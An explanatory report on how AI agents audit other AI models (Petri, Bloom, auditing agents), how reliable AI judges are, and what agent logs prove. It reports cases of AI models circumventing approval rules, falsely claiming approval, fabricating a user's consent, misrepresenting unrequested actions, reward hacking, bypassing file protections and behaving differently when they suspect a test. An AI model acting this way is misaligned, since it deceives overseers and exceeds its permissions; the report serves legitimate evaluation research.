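# Testing AI systems with AI agents: how reliable the tests are and whether action logs give accountability

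## How AI agents test other AI systems, and what their logs record

When AI agents test AI systems, one model invents a situation, a second acts in it, and a third reads the log and gives a verdict. Companies test their models this way before release, and government testers also use the method. The log records the session's instructions, messages and actions step by step. Agents doing ordinary work leave the same kind of log, and when something goes wrong, people use it to find out what the agent did and who is responsible.

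### Agents and chatbots

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. In a chatbot, a person reads the continuation and decides what to do. An agent wraps the same sort of model in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a web browser, a command line, a mail account or a payment system. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, which shapes the next request. This loop runs until the model outputs that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. It may take a handful of rounds, or thousands, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes.

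Definitions of an agent vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition to decide which products to catalogue. It requires autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct effects on the world, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice this meant, among other things, at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance and the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. The index also notes that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

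### A test from start to finish

A developer might want to know whether its AI purchasing agent for a university laboratory would get around a spending rule when somebody is in a hurry. The purchasing agent is the target, the AI system under test. The developer describes the concern in a sentence or two to the auditor, an AI model or agent that devises tests and runs them on the target.

The auditor begins by writing the target's standing instructions, which are to fill urgent requests the same day and to get the manager's approval for any purchase above €500. It makes up tools for requesting approval and placing orders. Then, posing as a staff member, it asks the target to buy two pumps tonight, at €390 each, because a freezer is failing. The auditor has invented the freezer, the manager and the supplier. When the target requests approval for €780, the auditor replies as a real system might,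 saying that the manager is away until Monday. The target places two separate orders of €390 and tells the staff member that it has bought the pumps with approval. If the target had waited until Monday, the auditor could have rewound the conversation and tried a more desperate message.

The judge, an AI model, then reads the log and scores the target's behaviour or marks it pass or fail. It might give this session 8 out of 10 for evading approval. The developer sorts a few hundred sessions by score and reads the worst ones.

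Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a tool of this kind called Petri in October 2025 and has used it in its checks on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions for each model, based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. An older Claude model served both as an auditor and as the judge, which scored every session on several dozen dimensions.

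Using AI agents to test other AI systems grew out of model-written evaluations, which are tests whose material is written by a language model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in evaluations where models play a role to work by Perez and colleagues (2022).

Developers began using AI agents as testers mostly because they were short of human hours. In the older method, red teaming, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour by hand. Slater and colleagues describe it as costly and hard to scale. Someone has to write the fake emails and documents, build the tools, run the model and read the output. Anthropic argues that the number and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what its researchers could test by hand.

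Agent tests can produce more logs than people can practically read. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an exercise in which the institute, a British government body, had agents built on nine models attempt 71 hacking puzzles. The exercise produced 6,390 logs, many as long as a novel. One person reading a log a day would need more than seventeen years to finish them. Evaluators can avoid this reading by reporting only the share of puzzles solved, but that figure doesn't show why agents failed. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a refusal lowers the pass rate as much as an inability to solve the puzzle.

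Anthropic lists several blind spots in its automated audit. Invented scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, flaws in a simulated computer can reveal to the target that it is being tested, most sessions are in English, and coverage of very long sessions is thin. Some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions. The company also warns that many of the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and it uses them mainly to compare models. From a score of 8, a reader could therefore infer little about how often the purchasing agent would split orders in a real laboratory.

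### Knowing the right outcome

An auditor can produce a hundred variants of the pump scenario in minutes, but deciding in which of them the target behaved properly is much harder. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a test run passed. It may be a known answer, a rule, a person or a judge model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a small program that identifies leap years. The program correctly reports that 1900 was not a leap year, but to check this the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The oracle problem is that for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

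Agents are harder to judge because one request can have several acceptable outcomes, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The purchasing agent could wait for the manager, buy one pump and explain why, or look for somebody else with authority to approve. An oracle that accepts only one of these outcomes wrongly fails the other two, while a looser oracle can pass runs that should fail. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, whose oracle compares the database at the end of a run with the one a reference solution would have left, and also searches the agent's replies for certain required strings. In the laboratory, a simple database check might look for any unapproved order above €500. It would find two orders of €390 and pass the run. Whether splitting the purchase broke the rule depends on the rule's purpose,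 which the database doesn't record.

A judge model is appealing largely because it can take the purpose of a rule into account, but the basis for its verdict can be unclear. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of software testing in which a language model wrote the oracle or helped to determine it. Just over half reached a verdict without a specification, meaning a written description of the intended behaviour. They treat "LLM as a judge" as the name of a mechanism. The term does not indicate whether the judge relied on a written policy, criteria that a person supplied or what the model learned in training. A developer who disputes a failed run can check the verdict against the laboratory's policy if it states that split orders count as one purchase, but without such a clause has only the model's opinion to dispute.

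A judge model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Suppose careful human reviewers read 100 of the purchasing agent's logs and find 20 violations: 5 single orders above the €500 limit without approval, and 15 split orders. A judge model that checks only for single orders above €500 reads each log three times and gives the same verdict each time. It fails the 5 logs with single orders above the limit and passes the other 95, including all 15 with split orders. Those 15 are false passes, runs that the evaluator passes and the human reference fails. The judge's reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, is perfect. Its validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure, is poor, because it caught only a quarter of the violations and more readings would repeat the same 15 errors. It still agrees with the reviewers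 on 85 of the 100 logs, because 80 contained no violation and it passed them all.

Real AI judges show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models each scored the same responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays. Models whose rankings matched human scores about equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in how harshly they marked, and averaging repeated scores made a model's marks more stable but no more accurate. The essay figures may not apply to agent logs, but the limits of averaging should, because it cancels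 random variation and leaves a constant bias unchanged.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore proposes that a verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant facts alone, such as renaming the pumps. It should also change after a small edit that alters those facts, such as giving the second order to a different department with its own budget. Judges in that study scored 0.945 on the first requirement and only 0.319 on the second.

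### What each line of a log establishes

Sources also call a log a transcript, a trajectory or a trace. Kirgis and colleagues divide its contents into inputs (everything the agent received before it acted), execution (reasoning, tool calls and their results) and outputs. They also want it to include the grader's instructions and decision. Suppose the laboratory starts using its purchasing agent, and the pump episode happens again with a real supplier. An abridged log might look like this.

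| Log entry | Content | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Fill urgent requests the same day; get approval above €500 | Both rules were in the agent's input before it acted |
| Staff message | Two pumps at €390 each, needed tonight | A request came from this account, though perhaps not from its owner |
| Approval request and result | €780 requested; manager away until Monday | The agent asked, and no approval came by this route |
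| Stated reasoning | Two orders of €390 stay under the limit | The model produced this text before ordering |
| First order and result | One pump, €390; supplier's confirmation number | The supplier's system accepted an order |
| Second order and result | One pump, €390; another confirmation number | Purchases now total €780, with no approval on record |
| Closing message | Pumps bought with approval | The agent told the staff member this; the approval result contradicts it |

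The supplier issued the confirmation numbers in the log, and anybody can check them with the supplier. The agent wrote the stated reasoning and the closing message itself. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) describes the general difficulty people face in working out what an agent did, why, and whether it had the right to do it, from a record that the agent largely produced.

Anthropic reports a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user to pass a check that required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Anthropic's monitoring found workarounds of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it examined, but a reader who saw only the approval entry would have believed that the user had consented. One remedy is to keep a second record that the agent does not write. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that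 independently captures tool traffic, shell commands and file changes, and uses a separate process to compare them with the agent's own report.

### Recorded, caused, responsible

Once someone has checked the pump log against the supplier's records, it shows that two orders went out without approval. Claims about why this happened and who was at fault each need their own evidence.

Start with the cause. The model's line about staying under the limit looks like an explanation, but the log shows only that the model produced those words, and the text may not describe the process that led to the orders. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

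contribution = P(harm, given the run as it happened) − P(harm, given the same run with that party's decisions neutralised)

The laboratory could estimate this by replaying the episode. If the agent splits the order in 60 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 once the same-day instruction is removed, the administrator who wrote that instruction has a contribution of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If an ordering tool that added up the day's purchases would have stopped every split order, the tool's supplier has a contribution of 0.6. The two figures add up to more than one because either change alone would have prevented most of the violations, so they cannot serve directly as shares of blame. They also cannot be estimated from a log alone, because they require experiments. Hu and colleagues regard the quantity as a theoretical anchor that replays and similar methods can only approximate.

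Responsibility in the same scheme has a further condition, that a reasonably informed actor in the party's position should have foreseen the harm. An administrator who writes two instructions that conflict whenever the manager is away could perhaps have foreseen the harm, while the supplier of a tool meant for businesses without spending limits perhaps could not. Contracts, manuals and earlier complaints provide the evidence for either view. The scheme assigns any responsibility it cannot assign to individual parties to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but did not. The arithmetic is clear, but people still have to decide what was foreseeable, and they will disagree.

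Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, in what order and on whose instruction. Accountability is the ability to decide whether the agent kept the rules and which person, organisation or component must answer for a breach. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for a usable record and argues that no agent system can be accountable without one. But a usable record is not enough to make a system accountable. The laboratory can trace every step of the pump purchase and still not know whether splitting an order broke its rule. This is the oracle problem again, now arising after the money has been spent.

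How far can developers and regulators trust tests that AI agents generate and verdicts that AI judges give? What can a log prove about what an agent did, what caused it and who is answerable for it?

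## Petri: a model that invents test conversations

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is free software for running tests like the one on the laboratory's purchasing agent. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it. According to Anthropic, a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on effort.

### From a seed to a score

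A Petri audit starts from a short description called a seed instruction, or seed. The auditor makes a plan from it and then has seven possible moves. It can write the target's standing instructions, send a message as a user, create a tool, supply the tool's result, roll the conversation back, or end it. It can also prefill, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue from there. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, prefilling is off by default because many leading models no longer allow it. The default limit for a conversation is 30 turns.

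The auditor writes everything the simulated tools return, so it has to keep its inventions consistent. An email that contradicts an earlier one can reveal that the office isn't real.

After a refusal, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another approach, and the target has no memory of the abandoned attempt. One seed can therefore produce several branches of conversation, which complicates the counting, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the AI Security Institute explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Suppose a target remarks in the first branch that this looks like a test, the auditor rolls back, and the target makes no such remark in the second. The rate of suspicion for this seed is 0% if only the last branch counts, 100% if a remark in any branch counts, and 50% as an average over branches. They measure all three rates separately.

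When the conversation ends, the judge scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites specific messages to justify each score. The dimensions include unprompted flattery, awareness of being tested and concerning behaviour in general. A high score is usually bad, though on one dimension it indicates admirable conduct. According to release notes from Meridian Labs, the judge model sometimes refuses to score a log, and Petri then keeps the log without a score. An average of the remaining scores could therefore leave out some of the worst conversations, because harmful material tends to provoke refusals.

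In Anthropic's worked example, on whistleblowing, the auditor gave the target the role of an autonomous agent in an invented organisation and assigned it a routine job, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing was deep in the files. Several targets tried to disclose it on their own initiative. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current systems because they often have incomplete information and misinterpret it.

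The researchers then varied one feature of the scenario at a time across seven models. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25. Scores fell when the instructions no longer gave the target freedom to act alone, when the organisation's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Without that freedom, GPT-5 scored below 0.05. Some models tried to report harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to minimise harm. Petri suits this kind of experiment because a researcher can change one element of a seed and rerun the scenario without rebuilding anything.

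### Scores that compare models

In October 2025, Anthropic's pilot tested 14 models using 111 seed scenarios on subjects such as deception, self-preservation and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's own new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. The company called the exercise "very provisional and extremely valuable" and acknowledged that the scenarios leave many unusual cases unexplored. It also acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made its score harder to compare.

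Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) brought the total to 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once, which produced 362 conversations per target. Three judges from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every conversation, for 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and misrepresenting them when questioned. Using several judges limits the influence of any one model's preferences, but the 1,086 scores come from only 181 situations.

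These scores, like those in Anthropic's later audits, are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour in question, a number that Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give the target a reason to deceive the user, and model A does so in 10 of them. If each deception scores 1 and everything else 0, model A's average is 10/181, or about 0.055. Replacing 20 unrelated seeds with 20 more that invite deception would double that average to about 0.11 without any change in the model. Model B, which deceives half as often, would go from 0.028 to 0.055, still half of model A's score.

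Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores, but they also depend on the seeds. If model A mostly lies about money and model B mostly lies about its own mistakes, adding seeds about money will make A look worse relative to B. A ranking therefore holds for a particular set of seeds, which researchers have so far written largely by brainstorming.

### Targets that suspect a test

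Evaluation awareness is a target's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when tested would get a reassuring score and then act differently in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to help judge whether a model has crossed one.

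When Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake, from suspicion caused by the task, since few real users ask a model to retrain its own successor. Testers can fix the environment, but they can't make the task ordinary if they want to test how models behave in rare and dangerous situations.

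Petri 2.0 had two remedies, both aimed mainly at the environment. A realism classifier, another model told to look for implausible behaviour, checked each of the auditor's moves before the target saw it and asked for a rewrite when needed. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the old seeds by hand. They added specific names and places, removed language implying that nobody was watching, made opportunities for misconduct subtler, and moved them later in the conversation. On Claude models, the new seeds alone cut the rate of voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% drop would take a model from voicing suspicion in 20% of conversations to about 10.5%.

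As a side effect of the changes, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic read the logs and concluded that this was probably because the temptation now came late and among mundane material, so some targets missed or ignored it. A target that never notices the incriminating email gets the same clean score as one that notices it and behaves well. The log can help to tell the two apart by showing whether the target opened the email, but a target can open an email without registering what it means.

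A larger gap in the measure is that a judge can count only suspicion that appears in the target's text, and a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. GPT-5 had a rate of zero in the institute's tests, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, and it wrote little when using tools. Rolling back can also hide suspicion, because an auditor that abandons branches where the target voices suspicion leaves a final branch without it. Anthropic refined Petri 2.0 by trying to reduce the suspicion that models put in writing. It expected unwritten suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

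Developers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. A passage from an Anthropic system card, reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes researchers suppressing one internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. In automated audits, the model then misbehaved moderately more and less often said that it was being tested. A tester who read only the text would have taken the second change as good news, without being able to tell that the signal had been limiting misbehaviour. Petri's users cannot repeat this experiment on a model they can access only through a company's online service.

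A target that knows it is being tested but guesses the test's purpose wrongly may look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

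### Measuring realism

Because spoken suspicion is an incomplete measure, researchers also ask whether a model can tell an audit from real use when somebody asks it to. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, pair the log of an audit with the log of a genuine session and ask a judge which is real. They repeat this against a set of genuine logs and calculate:

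realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real session ÷ all pairs

At 50% the judge does no better than chance, and at 5% it identifies the audit in 19 of 20 pairs. It is simpler to show a judge one log and ask how realistic it looks, but this works badly because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes very confidently labelled genuine sessions as tests. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the suspicion a model voices as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its ability to pick out audits on request as probably closer to an upper bound.

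Kissane and colleagues used the measure to study reward hacking, where a model follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. In five scenarios, the auditor asked the target, Sonnet 4.5, to fix a program that had to pass an impossible test, and told it not to modify the tests. Some auditors had to invent everything, while others could draw on a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions of commercial products), tool definitions and program code. The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

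The experiment is too small to show that realism hardly matters, or that Sonnet 4.5 cheats at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test. Each condition had 50 audits. If the target had cheated in about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would have been roughly 20 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 65% could have been mistaken for noise. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the study with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, cheating rose slightly in the more realistic audits, again with wide error bars.

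The more realistic audits were also still fairly easy to recognise, since the judge identified them in about two thirds of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in, and few of these audits may have come close to that level. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests another possible explanation for the null result, which is that the instruction to leave the tests alone gave the same hint about the purpose of the exercise in every condition, and real program code would not remove that hint. The null result is still evidence against a very large effect for this model and this kind of cheating.

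Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The library alone left the win rate near 0%. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and using both raised it to 19.3%. Even when the judge compared real logs with one another, it tended to mistake those containing harmful requests for tests. So a low win rate can result from an unusual subject as well as an unrealistic simulation.

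### Version 3.0 and later audits

The AI Security Institute had already improved the environment by building a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on top of Petri. Its testers based the imitation on how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers. On everyday programming tasks, the best of the models they asked could tell the imitation from the institute's real Claude Code sessions only 62% of the time. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary work. The testers could not change that without dropping the subject of the test.

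The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. Its judge model flagged some cases, but people who read a sample of them concluded that every case in the sample was a false alarm. The auditor, whose instructions gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal, sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable. In one case it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to teach the model to solve pupils' homework instead of offering teaching advice. Targets sometimes refused the altered request.

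Version 3.0, released in May 2026, separated the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently, and connected Petri with Bloom, a tool for measuring a single behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the real software of a coding agent, so the target receives the same standing instructions and tool definitions as in actual use. The realism classifier is now optional and off by default. If the model behind it refuses to assess a move, the move goes through unchecked.

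Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish together with a second technique, critique refinement. The auditor drafts several versions of each move, a copy of the target criticises them, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The table gives their results for critique refinement alone, on 149 seeds. "Concerning behaviour" is Petri's general score for misconduct.

| Target | Realism win rate, standard Petri | With critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
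|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The situations in the audits explain the split in the last column, much as in the whistleblowing example. In standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused openly harmful requests, went along with harm that a plausible colleague had placed inside routine work. The two sets of scores therefore measure partly different things, because greater realism changed the situations as well as making them harder to recognise as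 tests.

Making tests more realistic also uses computing power that could go elsewhere. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits with many branches, the worst branch showed more misconduct than critique refinement had found, but it looked less realistic. Dish raised the win rate for every target in coding scenarios, though only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 (from 9% to 21%) and GPT-5.5 (from 0.1% to 3%) were statistically significant, and it did not reduce the suspicion that targets voiced. In critique refinement, the model under test helps to design its own test, so copies of the model could collude. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion but did not investigate the risk.

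Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead took the opening of a real programming session from a public collection and had the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. A judge took these continuations for real in 42% of comparisons, against 43% for the unaltered sessions and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. In 900 audits, no target's output stated that it was in a test, and five expressed uncertainty. The 42% rate is high partly because the judge also reads the real opening, and 92% of the variation in the rate came from which session the auditor had continued. The win rates in these studies can't be compared directly, because the judges and the sets of real logs differed, although Ahlqvist and colleagues reused some of the logs from Kissane and colleagues' study.

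Lim and Neo's study offers a rough check against real use, which a win rate cannot. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bypassing file protections after a written instruction had forbidden it, while the two other targets stopped entirely. Moonshot itself had reported that Kimi K3 was excessively proactive. Such agreement between an audit and a developer's own experience is better evidence that the audit is valid than a judge's opinion that the log looks genuine.

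### Who should own the test

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. That independence matters because, in the pilot, Anthropic wrote the seeds, chose the auditor and judge, and reported that its own new model had come out best. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately favoured its model, but its decisions about which behaviours to include and how to weigh them could have affected the model's narrow lead over GPT-5.

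Petri's openness gives some protection against bias, whoever owns it. Anyone can read its seeds, replace them, or rerun an audit with a rival company's model as the judge. But some ties to Anthropic remain after the transfer. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power for Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, one of the senior researchers works there, and its models were among the targets. The AI Security Institute, which now develops Petri with Meridian Labs, provides a counterweight because it is a public body, although it too depends on companies for early access to their models.

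A neutral owner can do little about the weaknesses of automated audits. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that using current AI models as auditors limits what the tests can find. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection, which their scenarios could miss. Automated audits can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for high scores on a measure of concerning behaviour derived from Petri. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, including by pressuring targets into confessions. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare whole investigations and by including harmless targets in the training. Ordinary Petri auditors have not had this training, but a tester who keeps whichever seeds and auditors produce the highest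 scores creates a milder form of the same incentive to exaggerate.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats adversarial auditing as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use, and describes the limits of each. Outsiders can run Petri on a released model, but they rarely see a company's monitoring or the versions that staff use before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, and that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working to become such a tester.

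OpenAI has begun trying a limited version of the idea. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and will report to both the company and the public.

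## Auditing agents tried on models with planted behaviours

A Petri score can't measure how much the auditor missed, because nobody has a complete list of what a commercial model does wrong. To measure what auditors miss, researchers train a hidden trait, called a planted behaviour, into a model. They give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the trait is, then compare the auditor's report with the planted trait. The laboratory's developer could train a purchasing agent to split orders whenever the manager is away, and then count how many audits detect this.

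People played the first of these auditing games. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to investigate the model. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses the same method on a larger scale. But expert auditors are scarce, and a person can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier attempts, so testers can run it many times and calculate a success rate.

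### Three agents from July 2025

Anthropic built three auditing agents while testing Claude Opus 4 and gave each a separate auditing game. The first, the investigator, got the model that the human teams had examined. That model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training. The investigator won only if it identified this objective. Noticing a symptom, such as the model recommending bottled water too often, was not enough.

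A single investigator agent won 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%. The agent usually failed because it settled on an early hypothesis and kept pursuing it. Agents also lost track of their own work during long investigations, which a human would be less likely to do. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. In one winning run that Anthropic published, the agent spent the first 100 turns chatting with the model and cataloguing its oddities, searched the training data in turns 126 to 130, and was still working through subjects one by one at turn 780.

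Two advantages may have inflated these rates. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, though it took steps to limit the effect. The investigator could also search the model's training data and inspect the model's internal workings, which Anthropic found was key to winning. An outside auditor would rarely have either kind of access.

The second agent writes tests. A researcher names a behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user, and the agent designs, codes and runs a test for it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used ten models and ran the agent five times on each. The behaviours here came from written instructions to the model, not from training. A test succeeded if it distinguished the model with the behaviour from the same model without it, and 44 of the 50 tests (88%) did. The failures were concentrated in a few behaviours that were either subtle, such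 as self-promotion and doing deliberately poor work on safety research, or hard to provoke, such as writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

Anthropic summarises this result by saying that 88% of the tests "measure what they're supposed to". The criterion is a little weaker than that, because a test only has to separate a model with the planted behaviour from an ordinary one. A test for flattery that really measured general warmth would also do this, and would then give a misleading score to a model that is warm but honest.

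The third agent, the red-teamer, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without knowing what it is looking for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, and VentureBeat says it struggled with the same kinds as the test-writing agent. Because the sample is so small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, even if the ten were drawn at random from all the behaviours that matter. A behaviour counted as found if it appeared among many potentially concerning logs, which a person then had to review.

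### Bloom: measuring one named behaviour

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a free tool that does much the same job as Anthropic's test-writing agent. It works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** An agent reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any example logs, and writes a fuller account of what to look for and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** The agent invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. For the purchasing agent, each would specify an urgent need, a staff member, the standing instructions and the available tools.
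3. **Rollout.** An agent plays the user and the tools in every scenario, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its turn limit.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each log from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of logs that score 7 or more. The scenarios differ on every run, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings with any result. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a later version in which a researcher can edit the output of one stage before starting the next.

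To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues again used written instructions, hidden from the judge, to produce ten behaviours from Anthropic's 2025 study. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the ordinary version, and repeated this three times. It clearly distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. According to Anthropic, the model told to defend the dignity of inanimate objects did so in about 70% of conversations, compared with almost none for the ordinary model.

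The tenth behaviour was self-promotion. The researchers read the logs and found that the ordinary Claude model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. The ordinary model also wrote code that only appeared to pass its tests in about 39% of conversations. Planting a behaviour therefore gives a reliable answer only for the altered model, because the comparison model may have the same fault naturally.

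The validation shows that Bloom can measure a behaviour, but not that it can discover one, because the researchers gave it the same description they had used to instruct the altered model. Even with that description, the results depended on which model acted as auditor. One altered model was instructed to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered model's average score was only about one point above the ordinary model's, compared with about six points above it with the other auditors. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely showed the behaviour.

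### What 40 logs can establish

Bloom's rates also depend on its judge. The team scored 40 logs by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared its scores with those of 11 judge models. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the logs in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, and GPT-OSS-120B was lowest at 0.23.

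Forty logs are enough to show that Opus 4.1 broadly agrees with these human readers and that GPT-OSS-120B does not. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.73 to 0.93, while the interval for GPT-OSS-120B's 0.23 has an upper limit near 0.5. The gap between the top two judges is less certain. The best of 11 scores is also likely to be somewhat inflated by chance, and Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes Claude models had made. They chose logs from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in an ordinary audit, where most logs may score low.

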